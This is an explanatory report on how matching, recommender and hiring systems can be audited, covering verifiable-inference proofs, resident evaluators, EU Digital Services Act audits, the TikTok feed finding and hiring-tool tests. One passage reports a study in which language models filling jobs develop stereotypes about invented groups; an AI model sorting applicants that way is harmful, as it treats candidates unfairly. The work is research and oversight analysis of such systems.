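An operator that knows which records an inspector will open could still prepare flattering answers for them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) combines a commitment with private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without the database's holder learning which one. The operator then cannot single out the inspector's questions, and the commitment prevents it from swapping the entries.

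### Proofs that hide the data

So far the inspector has had to read the records. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can convince her that a statement is true without showing the data behind it. For instance, the introduction service could prove that Noor had the highest score under the rule it committed to, while keeping every freelancer's score secret.

In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for the candidate search. Many search services turn each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers, and return the items closest to a query. A provider could quietly search fewer items than it promised, use an old copy of the database, or suppress items that embarrass a sponsor. V3DB's operator publishes a commitment to each version of the database and answers queries as usual. If someone disputes a result, the operator produces a proof that running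 the published procedure on that version returns exactly that result.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds, but producing one takes much more computation. To reduce that computation, V3DB sorts items into groups of equal size and searches only the groups nearest to the query. It then proves that the selection is consistent instead of repeating every step of the sorting inside the proof. This made proving up to 22 times as fast as with a more direct design and cut peak memory by up to 40 per cent. V3DB does not cover the conversion of the query into numbers, and it cannot force an operator to produce a proof, so a regulator would have to treat a refusal as a breach.

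An alternative is secure hardware, in which a protected part of the processor runs the search and certifies which code it ran. As Qiu and colleagues point out, this shifts trust to the hardware's maker, and the protection has to be on for every query, including the many that nobody will dispute.

An operator can also prove how it trained its model. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), a provider commits to its training data and proves that it trained its model on that data. The provider can then answer an agreed question, such as whether the model suppresses certain posts, and prove that the answer is correct. This cost as little as $10 for a small recommender tested on film ratings. The method keeps the model's weights secret but reveals its architecture.

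Large language models are much harder to verify. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) cited a 2024 system in reporting that zero-knowledge checks of their replies were thousands of times slower than ordinary use. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced a given reply. Anthropic, an AI developer, built it with academic and industry collaborators. One danger Anthropic cites is a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

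Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparation, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Proving speed on one H100, a high-end AI chip | About 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
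| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Computing cost compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Suppose the introduction service used such a model to judge each of its 38 candidates in a separate request of 1,024 tokens. At these speeds, proving Noor's introduction would take one chip about 6 minutes, and checking it would take about 11 minutes. Proving a million introductions a day would require about 4,100 chips running continuously.

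Random checks take far less computing. If the service secretly uses a weaker model for 1 per cent of its introductions, an inspector who demands proofs for 300 random introductions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these. One chip could produce the 300 proofs in about 30 hours. The service must commit to the replies in its log before the inspector demands proofs, because otherwise it could run the right model afterwards.

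FlashProve is a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code are consistent, so someone has to check this by hand. Still, producing a proof for a single disputed match is now practical, at least for models of this size.

### What a valid proof leaves open

All these proofs could succeed for Noor's introduction, because the service committed to version 14.2 of its rule, gave commission a weight of 0.2 and calculated correctly. A proof would confirm that Noor came first under this rule, but not that a service should rank freelancers by the commission they pay. Similarly, V3DB could prove that a published filter worked as specified when it left out the clinic's vacancy because of the vacancy's unusual title.

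The inputs may also be false. The proof is still valid if Noor never worked for a museum or the service misread Petra's calendar. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against manipulation of the training data. To check Noor's claim, an inspector would have to contact the museums, much as a school has to check an address.

Finally, a hash tree can prove that a record is in the log, but not that every introduction has a record. The service could make an introduction by telephone as a favour and log nothing. Signed receipts would help, because both participants could check that their record appears under the published root. Inspectors could also compare the number of logged introductions with the number of invoices. But Petra gets no receipt unless the service notifies everyone it considered, which would reveal the museum's plans to 37 other freelancers.

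### Resident inspectors

No proof can cover a telephone call or a manager's reason for choosing a weight, so inspectors need to read internal papers and talk to staff. Some industries have them do this permanently. Bank regulators, for example, station examiners inside the largest banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a similar arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

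*Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

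METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early case of an inspector seeing more than it could publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it saw.

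Anthropic and METR designed these terms to assess the risks of AI models, not to oversee matching systems. A resident at a job board could read the experiments behind a new weight for revenue, sit in on the meeting that approves it and ask engineers what a field means. But the exception for customer data would need to be much narrower, because nearly all the evidence about who met whom is customer data. Under the current terms, the operator could redact most of a report without going beyond the agreed categories.

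Anthropic also chose to let METR in. An operator with something to hide is unlikely to do the same, so inspectors of matching systems would need legal powers to enter, like those of bank examiners.

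## What have the EU's required audits found?

Under the DSA, the European Commission can inspect only the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 69 lets its inspectors enter a company's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its algorithms. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to help. But the platforms themselves and the auditors they hire do most of the routine checking.

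| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language, and make any choice between them easy to reach |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including those its recommender systems create |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report |
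| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Explain its algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or mental well-being. Article 27 covers most online platforms, but the other duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would not apply to a small job board like the nurse's.

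The list of very large services goes well beyond social media. Peers's legal summary, *Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions LinkedIn, Booking.com, Zalando and AliExpress. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine. They have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking these rules, so users of the largest services depend on the Commission to enforce them.

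For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is one of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform must make them or publicly explain why not.

### Four audits compared

The first audit reports came out at the end of 2024. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which total about 180 pages. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers examined three rules for each platform, making 12 cases, and recorded how the auditor checked compliance, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

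| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed works (27(3), 38) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period |
| No ads based on profiling for minors (28(2)) | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta showed known minors no ads | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so left age checks unexamined |
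| No ads based on profiling with sensitive data (26(3)) | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Relied on a contract that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested that a filter blocked forbidden keywords |

EY examined how YouTube's settings affected the recommendations. At Facebook and Instagram, it mainly checked that users could find the settings, so a setting that had no effect could have passed. Its reports on the two platforms were nearly identical.

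The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that KPMG asked a harder question about TikTok and found that the settings did alter the recommendations. But KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems during the period. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. An auditor that admits gaps in its evidence can therefore make its client look worse than a less careful auditor would.

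Solarova and colleagues suggest that the opinions may reflect the auditors' methods more than differences between the platforms. Their sample of three companies and two audit firms is too small to settle this. The researchers also had only the public versions of the reports, without the confidential annexes, and did not include X, whose auditor was the most critical.

All three checks on sensitive data can miss an ad that targets a sensitive group indirectly. Suppose an advertiser cannot select people with diabetes but can select people who watch sugar-free recipes. The ad passes because the menu contains no sensitive category, the contract makes someone else responsible for the data, and the ad contains no forbidden word. It may still reach mostly people with diabetes.

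### Terms that nobody defined

Auditors could choose such different tests partly because the DSA leaves important terms undefined. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared how platforms defined them for their auditors. TikTok defined "main parameters" as "broad categories of signals", namely information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. Snap defined them as the "primary factors determining output". The audits of YouTube and X contain no definition.

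Article 27 also requires the choice between recommender systems to be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest took this to mean a pop-up and later a couple of clicks in the settings. Snap took "easily accessible" to mean "available to all users". TikTok's definition is blacked out in the public report.

Under its own definition, TikTok has to tell users only that their interactions influence the feed, not whether the time they spend on a video counts for more than tapping "not interested".

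In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel argues that auditors should have interpreted the law themselves. EY's contract with Meta ruled this out by stating that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY mostly copied its audit criteria from the text of the DSA and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any, so it was checking Meta against Meta's reading of the law.

Holznagel gives Article 38 as an example of what this can miss. Campaigners had complained that the no-profiling option on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning it did not stay on. EY did not raise the problem, presumably because it never asked whether Article 38 requires the choice to last.

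Publishing the definitions is still useful because outsiders can now dispute them. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. EY's report disclosed that for Facebook this starts at seven infringements in a year and leads to a 24-hour block.

The auditors were especially cautious about algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did read YouTube's documentation and code, and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This confirms what the main parameters are, but a user's feed also depends on how YouTube combines them.

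### Auditors who stop when regulators start

EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating both companies. In both audits, these provisions included the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and researchers' access to public data. EY reasoned that the Commission might have significant evidence that EY had not seen.

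The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, recommends this approach in many cases. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows it. He adds that EY could not blame a lack of cooperation, since it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

The auditors' worry is understandable, because a firm whose opinion later conflicts with the Commission's decision might face legal or professional trouble. But an investigation is a sign that a platform may be breaking a rule, so the practice means there is no audit where one would be most useful.

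Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews the opinions on Articles 34 and 35 in all 19 first-round audit reports. Most were positive or positive with comments. Only X received negative opinions. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received disclaimers, meaning the auditor declined to give an opinion.

In their comments, auditors mostly asked for better procedures. Platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to conduct these assessments, but did not name any feature that lacked a required one. They may have found nothing wrong, but readers cannot tell because the reports describe the evidence only vaguely.

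### X changes its auditor

X hired FTI Consulting rather than one of the large accounting firms. FTI gave its opinions even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it.

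FTI also criticised how X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

FTI's audit of X was the most critical of the first round, but it included less testing of X's recommender systems than planned. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that FTI cut back the testing because the experts it needed were not available.

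X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round of audits, published in late November 2025. BDO followed the Contact Group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. AliExpress was the only other service of the 19 to change auditor.

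Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, which is why other EU rules require companies to do it periodically. X may have had other reasons for changing. But the change replaced negative opinions on risk management with no opinion, even though X had declined to fix what FTI criticised.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three transparency duties. X used a blue checkmark that misled users about whether X had verified an account, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and did not give researchers proper access to public data. None of these duties concerns how X ranks posts. The Commission was still investigating X's risk management at the time.

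### The third round

Some of the 2026 reports were still unpublished on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. One published audit found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, because it refuses to verify ages across its site. Pornhub's auditor is FTI, the firm X dropped, so a platform can keep an auditor that criticises it. However, Pornhub has not acted on the criticism.

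Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which they did not do in the previous round. This supports the Knight-Georgetown Institute's argument for common definitions, since companies refer to a standard once the Commission provides one. It is less clear what the comparisons prove, because they can rest on a company's own assessment, as with Meta's statement that it has "fully integrated" the guidelines.

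The numbers in these reports can also be hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos TikTok hosts, a reader cannot tell whether it labelled nearly all of them or a small share.

### The finding against TikTok's feed

KPMG's first audit gave no opinion on TikTok's risk management because the European Commission was investigating it. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced the result of one part of that investigation in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It preliminarily found that the feed can lead users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

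The Commission found that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender system leads users into rabbit holes, and that its countermeasures do not work well enough. TikTok tries to vary the videos in the feed, but similar ones still come up too often. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

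The Commission's explanation is that the system gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. A simple formula with invented numbers shows how this could happen, though TikTok's real formula is far more complicated. Suppose a feed ranks videos by w × predicted viewing time + (1 − w) × stated preference, where w is the weight given to viewing time, and viewing time and preference are both scored from 0 to 1. A user tends to linger on sad videos but has tapped "not interested" on them.

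| Video | Viewing time | Stated preference | Score if w = 0.7 | Score if w = 0.3 | Score if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The sad video ranks first whenever viewing time gets more than half the weight. The user's tap still lowers the video's score, so TikTok could truthfully tell her that the button affects her feed.

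The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. It also wants TikTok to disable viewing time as a signal, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a blog post that quotes the press release. In the formula, this means setting w to 0. An inspector can verify more easily that a system ignores an input than that the input's weight is low enough. But many users never press a button, so the feed would have much less information about what they like. The change would also be large, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that viewing time was the strongest signal.

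TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission must consult a board of national regulators before deciding whether to drop the case or find a breach, for which it could fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as it did over advertising transparency in December 2025.

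### What TikTok had measured

TikTok's own risk assessment supports part of the Commission's case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 version. In that assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on one theme, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm well-being even if each video follows its rules. But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rates the whole category "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after them.

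TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the measure against repetition applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also does not state how much repetition it tolerates.

TikTok identified a risk, rated it, described a safeguard and rated the risk again. An auditor could accept each of these steps without noticing that the evidence does not measure what the safeguard is supposed to change.

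TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Such a group lets a company compare how much repetition users see with and without the changes.

Commission officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One official said the team had enough information without the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking them.

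### Procedures or behaviour?

The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts. It offers five techniques: inspecting documents, watching staff carry out a procedure, asking people, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. The standard suits systems that stay the same until someone deliberately changes them. An invoice approval step that works in March will probably still work in June, but a recommender system may behave differently by then because it has learned from new data.

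Accounting firms have advantages over researchers. They can examine staffing, security, complaints handling and content moderation, which researchers cannot observe through test accounts. The DSA gives the firms access to all relevant data. They also audit every service every year, while researchers study the platforms they find interesting or can afford to test.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural audits that run for days or weeks. To test TikTok's safeguard directly, an auditor could have half of its automated accounts tap "not interested" on a theme and count how often the theme returned. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are technically demanding and often hard to replicate. A test could also miss an effect that only vulnerable users experience, which is one reason the Commission needed psychologists as well as data.

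Auditors can already repeat a procedure independently, which is one of the five techniques. The Commission's audit rules also require tests, including of algorithms, when an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel argues that years of research, press reports and leaks about recommender systems should have given any auditor such doubts. If he is right, the first auditors could have tested the feeds and were arguably required to.

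More detailed rules from the Commission would make audits easier to compare. But if every auditor ran the same test of the "not interested" button, a platform could make the button work well only in that test. Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards may not fit different platforms or keep up with their changes. A workable compromise might be to specify the outcome auditors must measure, such as how often a rejected theme returns, and let them choose the accounts, themes and dates.

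### Who pays the auditor

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors that have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters they audit. These rules stop a platform from paying for a particular opinion, but it can still hire a more lenient firm the next year, and auditors know this when they write their reports.

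X's case shows that a platform can replace its auditor, but not how often the prospect of being replaced changes an auditor's opinion. Nearly all platforms kept their auditors for the second round. They may have been satisfied with competent auditors, or the auditors may have given them no reason to leave. The reports alone don't show which explanation is right.

Researchers have suggested rotating audit firms or setting up publicly funded auditors. Rotation would not have helped with X if the next firm had also belonged to the Contact Group. A public auditor would remove the platform's choice of auditor. The DSA already partly provides for one, because Article 72 lets the Commission appoint its own auditors and the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. Platforms would still fund the audits through this fee, but they could not switch to another firm.

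### Researchers' access to data

Researchers can check the platforms without being paid by them, but they need data, which Article 40 lets them get in two ways. They can ask a platform for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and view counts. They can also apply for internal data, under a delegated act (a set of detailed rules from the Commission) that took effect on 29 October 2025. A national regulator vets the researchers and their project, which must concern systemic risks, and then requests the data from the platform. The platform can ask for changes to the request to protect its security or trade secrets.

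There is little public evidence so far of what the second route has delivered, but the problems with the first are better known. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* notes that in October 2025 the Commission adopted preliminary findings on TikTok's data access for researchers. In December, the Commission fined X, partly over the same duty. The first-round audits of Facebook and TikTok did not help, because the auditors had skipped this duty as well.

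Public data would not have settled the dispute over TikTok's feed. Posts and view counts show what is popular, but not the order in which a user saw videos or which ones she had asked not to see. Researchers need access to TikTok's internal data for that. With it, they could request figures on how often a theme comes back after a user has rejected it, which TikTok's risk assessment does not include.

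## How can systems that route jobs and work be checked?

The DSA's audits don't cover much of the software that decides who gets work, such as smaller delivery apps and the screening tools that employers buy. Errors in this software can do more harm than a poor match in a video feed, which wastes a few seconds. A wrongly rejected applicant can lose months of income, and a courier whom the dispatch system passes over loses that evening's pay. The duty to check these systems comes mostly from employment law and newer rules on platform work and AI.

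### One CV, ten scores

The easiest test of a scoring tool is to give it the same application more than once. In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, which reports such a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's staff wrote one CV for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. They then created ten identical vacancies for each job and sent that job's CV to all ten.

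Talenteria scored the legal CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications 28 per cent, though it scored the other two differently. An employer who rejected everyone below 6 on Talenteria would have rejected two of the ten identical legal applications. When the researchers later set that cutoff, Talenteria rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

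The staff also had ChatGPT write CVs from the job advertisement and a list of their previous jobs. These CVs contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]", yet both platforms scored them above the CVs people had written. Privacy International suggests that keyword matching may explain this. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the human CVs were bare lists of education and jobs, while ChatGPT could copy from the whole advertisement. A person who borrowed the advertisement's wording might have scored just as well.

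Manatal and Talenteria both wrote a summary of each candidate but did not show how they calculated the score. When the researchers added a language requirement on Manatal, a candidate's score rose from 60 to 70 per cent, although the CV mentioned no language skills. Talenteria gave one star out of four to an answer that listed C++, Python and "JS" (JavaScript), because Java and C# were missing.

Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is to be expected and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It has since changed its AI model and now lets recruiters override scores. Manatal did not reply. The test used two people's CVs on free trial accounts, so it cannot show how often real applicants lose out this way. Talenteria's comparison with human reviewers is fair, but variation is easier to reduce in software. A platform could score each CV several times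 and use the average, or send everyone near the cutoff to a recruiter.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

Repeating one application will not reveal a bias that a system develops over many decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and the University of Chicago looked for this kind of bias with a game that psychologists had already used with people. Language models had to fill 40 jobs in a fictional city. For each job, the model chose among four applicants, one from each of the groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success at every job, but the model was not told this.

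The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a model sorted the groups into different types, the researchers used an index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

index = 2 − average over the groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. The index ranges from 0, when every group is spread evenly over the four types, to 2, when each group gets only one type. A group split equally between two types contributes 1. Random hiring still scores about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group seldom divide evenly.

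| Who made the hires | Index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a direct answer | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

In most models, the pairing of groups with jobs varied widely between runs, which suggests that the stereotypes came from early luck rather than the training data. A model that hired a Tufa doctor who succeeded kept hiring Tufa doctors. Nine in ten hires succeeded whomever it chose, so it had little reason to try anyone else. An employer who looked only at the success rate would not have noticed the stereotyping.

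When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the models tried more groups and sorted them less. Asking the models to be fair helped somewhat, but a bonus for variety worked much better. It gave one point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. With this bonus, nearly all the models scored below the random baseline, though Gemini remained biased. The bonus can lower the number of successful hires when groups really differ, for instance in education.

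Real applications include more than the applicant's group. In a related task about resettling refugees, most models sorted people less by ethnicity when they were also given their age and education. The models tested are no longer the latest, but better models may not solve the problem, since the newer and larger models in each family sorted the groups more. An inspector checking a hiring agent that stores information about past hires would have to test it over a long series of decisions with feedback and see what it had stored.

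### Dispatch and pay

In gig work, the system makes a new match every few minutes, and small changes in how it assigns jobs add up. A driver's hourly income is roughly her earnings per hour with a passenger multiplied by the share of her working time she has one. If she earns £30 per hour with a passenger and has one 60 per cent of the time, she makes £18 an hour before costs. If the dispatch system gives her fewer jobs and the share falls to 50 per cent, she makes £15, although no fare has changed. She can't tell from her own phone whether the evening was quiet or the jobs went to other drivers.

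In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers in the UK to look beyond a single driver's data. They analysed 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing there. After the change, drivers' pay was lower and Uber kept a larger share of the fare. Drivers also waited longer for jobs, and their pay was less predictable and varied more from driver to driver.

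The drivers were volunteers, and comparing two periods cannot separate the new algorithm's effects from those of other changes, such as more drivers on the road. Uber could resolve much of this uncertainty by showing how its system would have assigned and priced the same trips under the old rules. The study still showed whether the change had hurt many drivers or only one, which no driver could have determined alone.

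### The impact ratio

For hiring software, New York City requires a particular calculation. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

US federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is why people call it the four-fifths rule. It is a rule of thumb and does not by itself establish discrimination. Chance also has to be considered. In this example the usual test gives:

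z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.63

The 0.25 is the selection rate for both groups combined. Here z is below 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, so a gap of this size among 200 applicants could well be due to chance. With the same rates and 200 applicants in each group, z would be 2.31 and the gap would be statistically significant.

Selection rates are harder to interpret for small groups. If a tool selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would bring it to 1. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids meaningless numbers, but it often means that nobody reports results for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants year after year, even though data from several years could be combined.

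The ratio also depends on which jobs the auditor puts together:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for A |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for B |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

A model that made only Tufas doctors and only Wekis janitors could pass in the same way. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the problem in real decisions. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black candidates and 58.3 per cent from white candidates, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had a ratio below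 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions.

Only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, so the true figures may differ. Still, the authors object to reporting totals alone, which Fortune (2026) quotes them as calling an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete," reading of the federal guidance.

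### What a good ratio can hide

The impact ratio compares selection rates among people who applied. Suppose 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women live near a garage, and everyone who sees its job advertisement applies. The advertisement reaches all the men but only 40 of the women, as can happen when a platform's delivery system skews the audience. The screening tool then selects a quarter of each group of applicants, 50 men and 10 women. The impact ratio is 1.00, but it would be 0.20 if it were calculated from everyone who was qualified.

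The ratio also doesn't measure validity, which is whether the score predicts who can do the job. A tool that chose people at random would get a ratio close to 1.00. So would one that gave the same CV 5.5 on Monday and 7.23 on Tuesday, as long as it was equally erratic with everyone. A sound test of a skill the job requires can produce a ratio below 0.8, and US law lets an employer defend such a test by showing that it is job-related. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs data on how the people hired performed, and will seldom learn how the people rejected would have done.

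A system can also select groups at equal rates while judging them by different standards. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the freelance marketplace Malt found little average discrimination by a language model, but the same signs of productivity counted for more in some groups than in others. If a degree helps men more and experience helps women more, men and women can be selected at the same rate even though a man and a woman with the same CV get different results.

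An audit of one employer cannot detect people whom every employer rejects. At pymetrics, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was also rejected by the others using the same model. The company also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect later applications throughout that period. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 test applications to large US firms. Real applicants probably differ more in ability than test applications do, which could explain part of the contrast, but it would not change the fact that companies shared models.

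Language models could spread the same problem across vendors. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models from ten providers and found shared biases. Between 12.2 and 21.7 per cent of applicants were rejected by all of them, depending on the applicants' demographic group.

### New York's audits in practice

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, applies these ratios to automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion in the city. It does not require employers to reach any particular ratio. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

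The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test. As a result, if an employer has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, calls this situation "null compliance".

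In *Auditing the Audits* (2025, not the Twitter simulation paper of the same name), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and found 116. Some used scores that the auditor had produced with a random number generator, so they did not test the tool. Others pooled data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included data on few or none of its own applicants.

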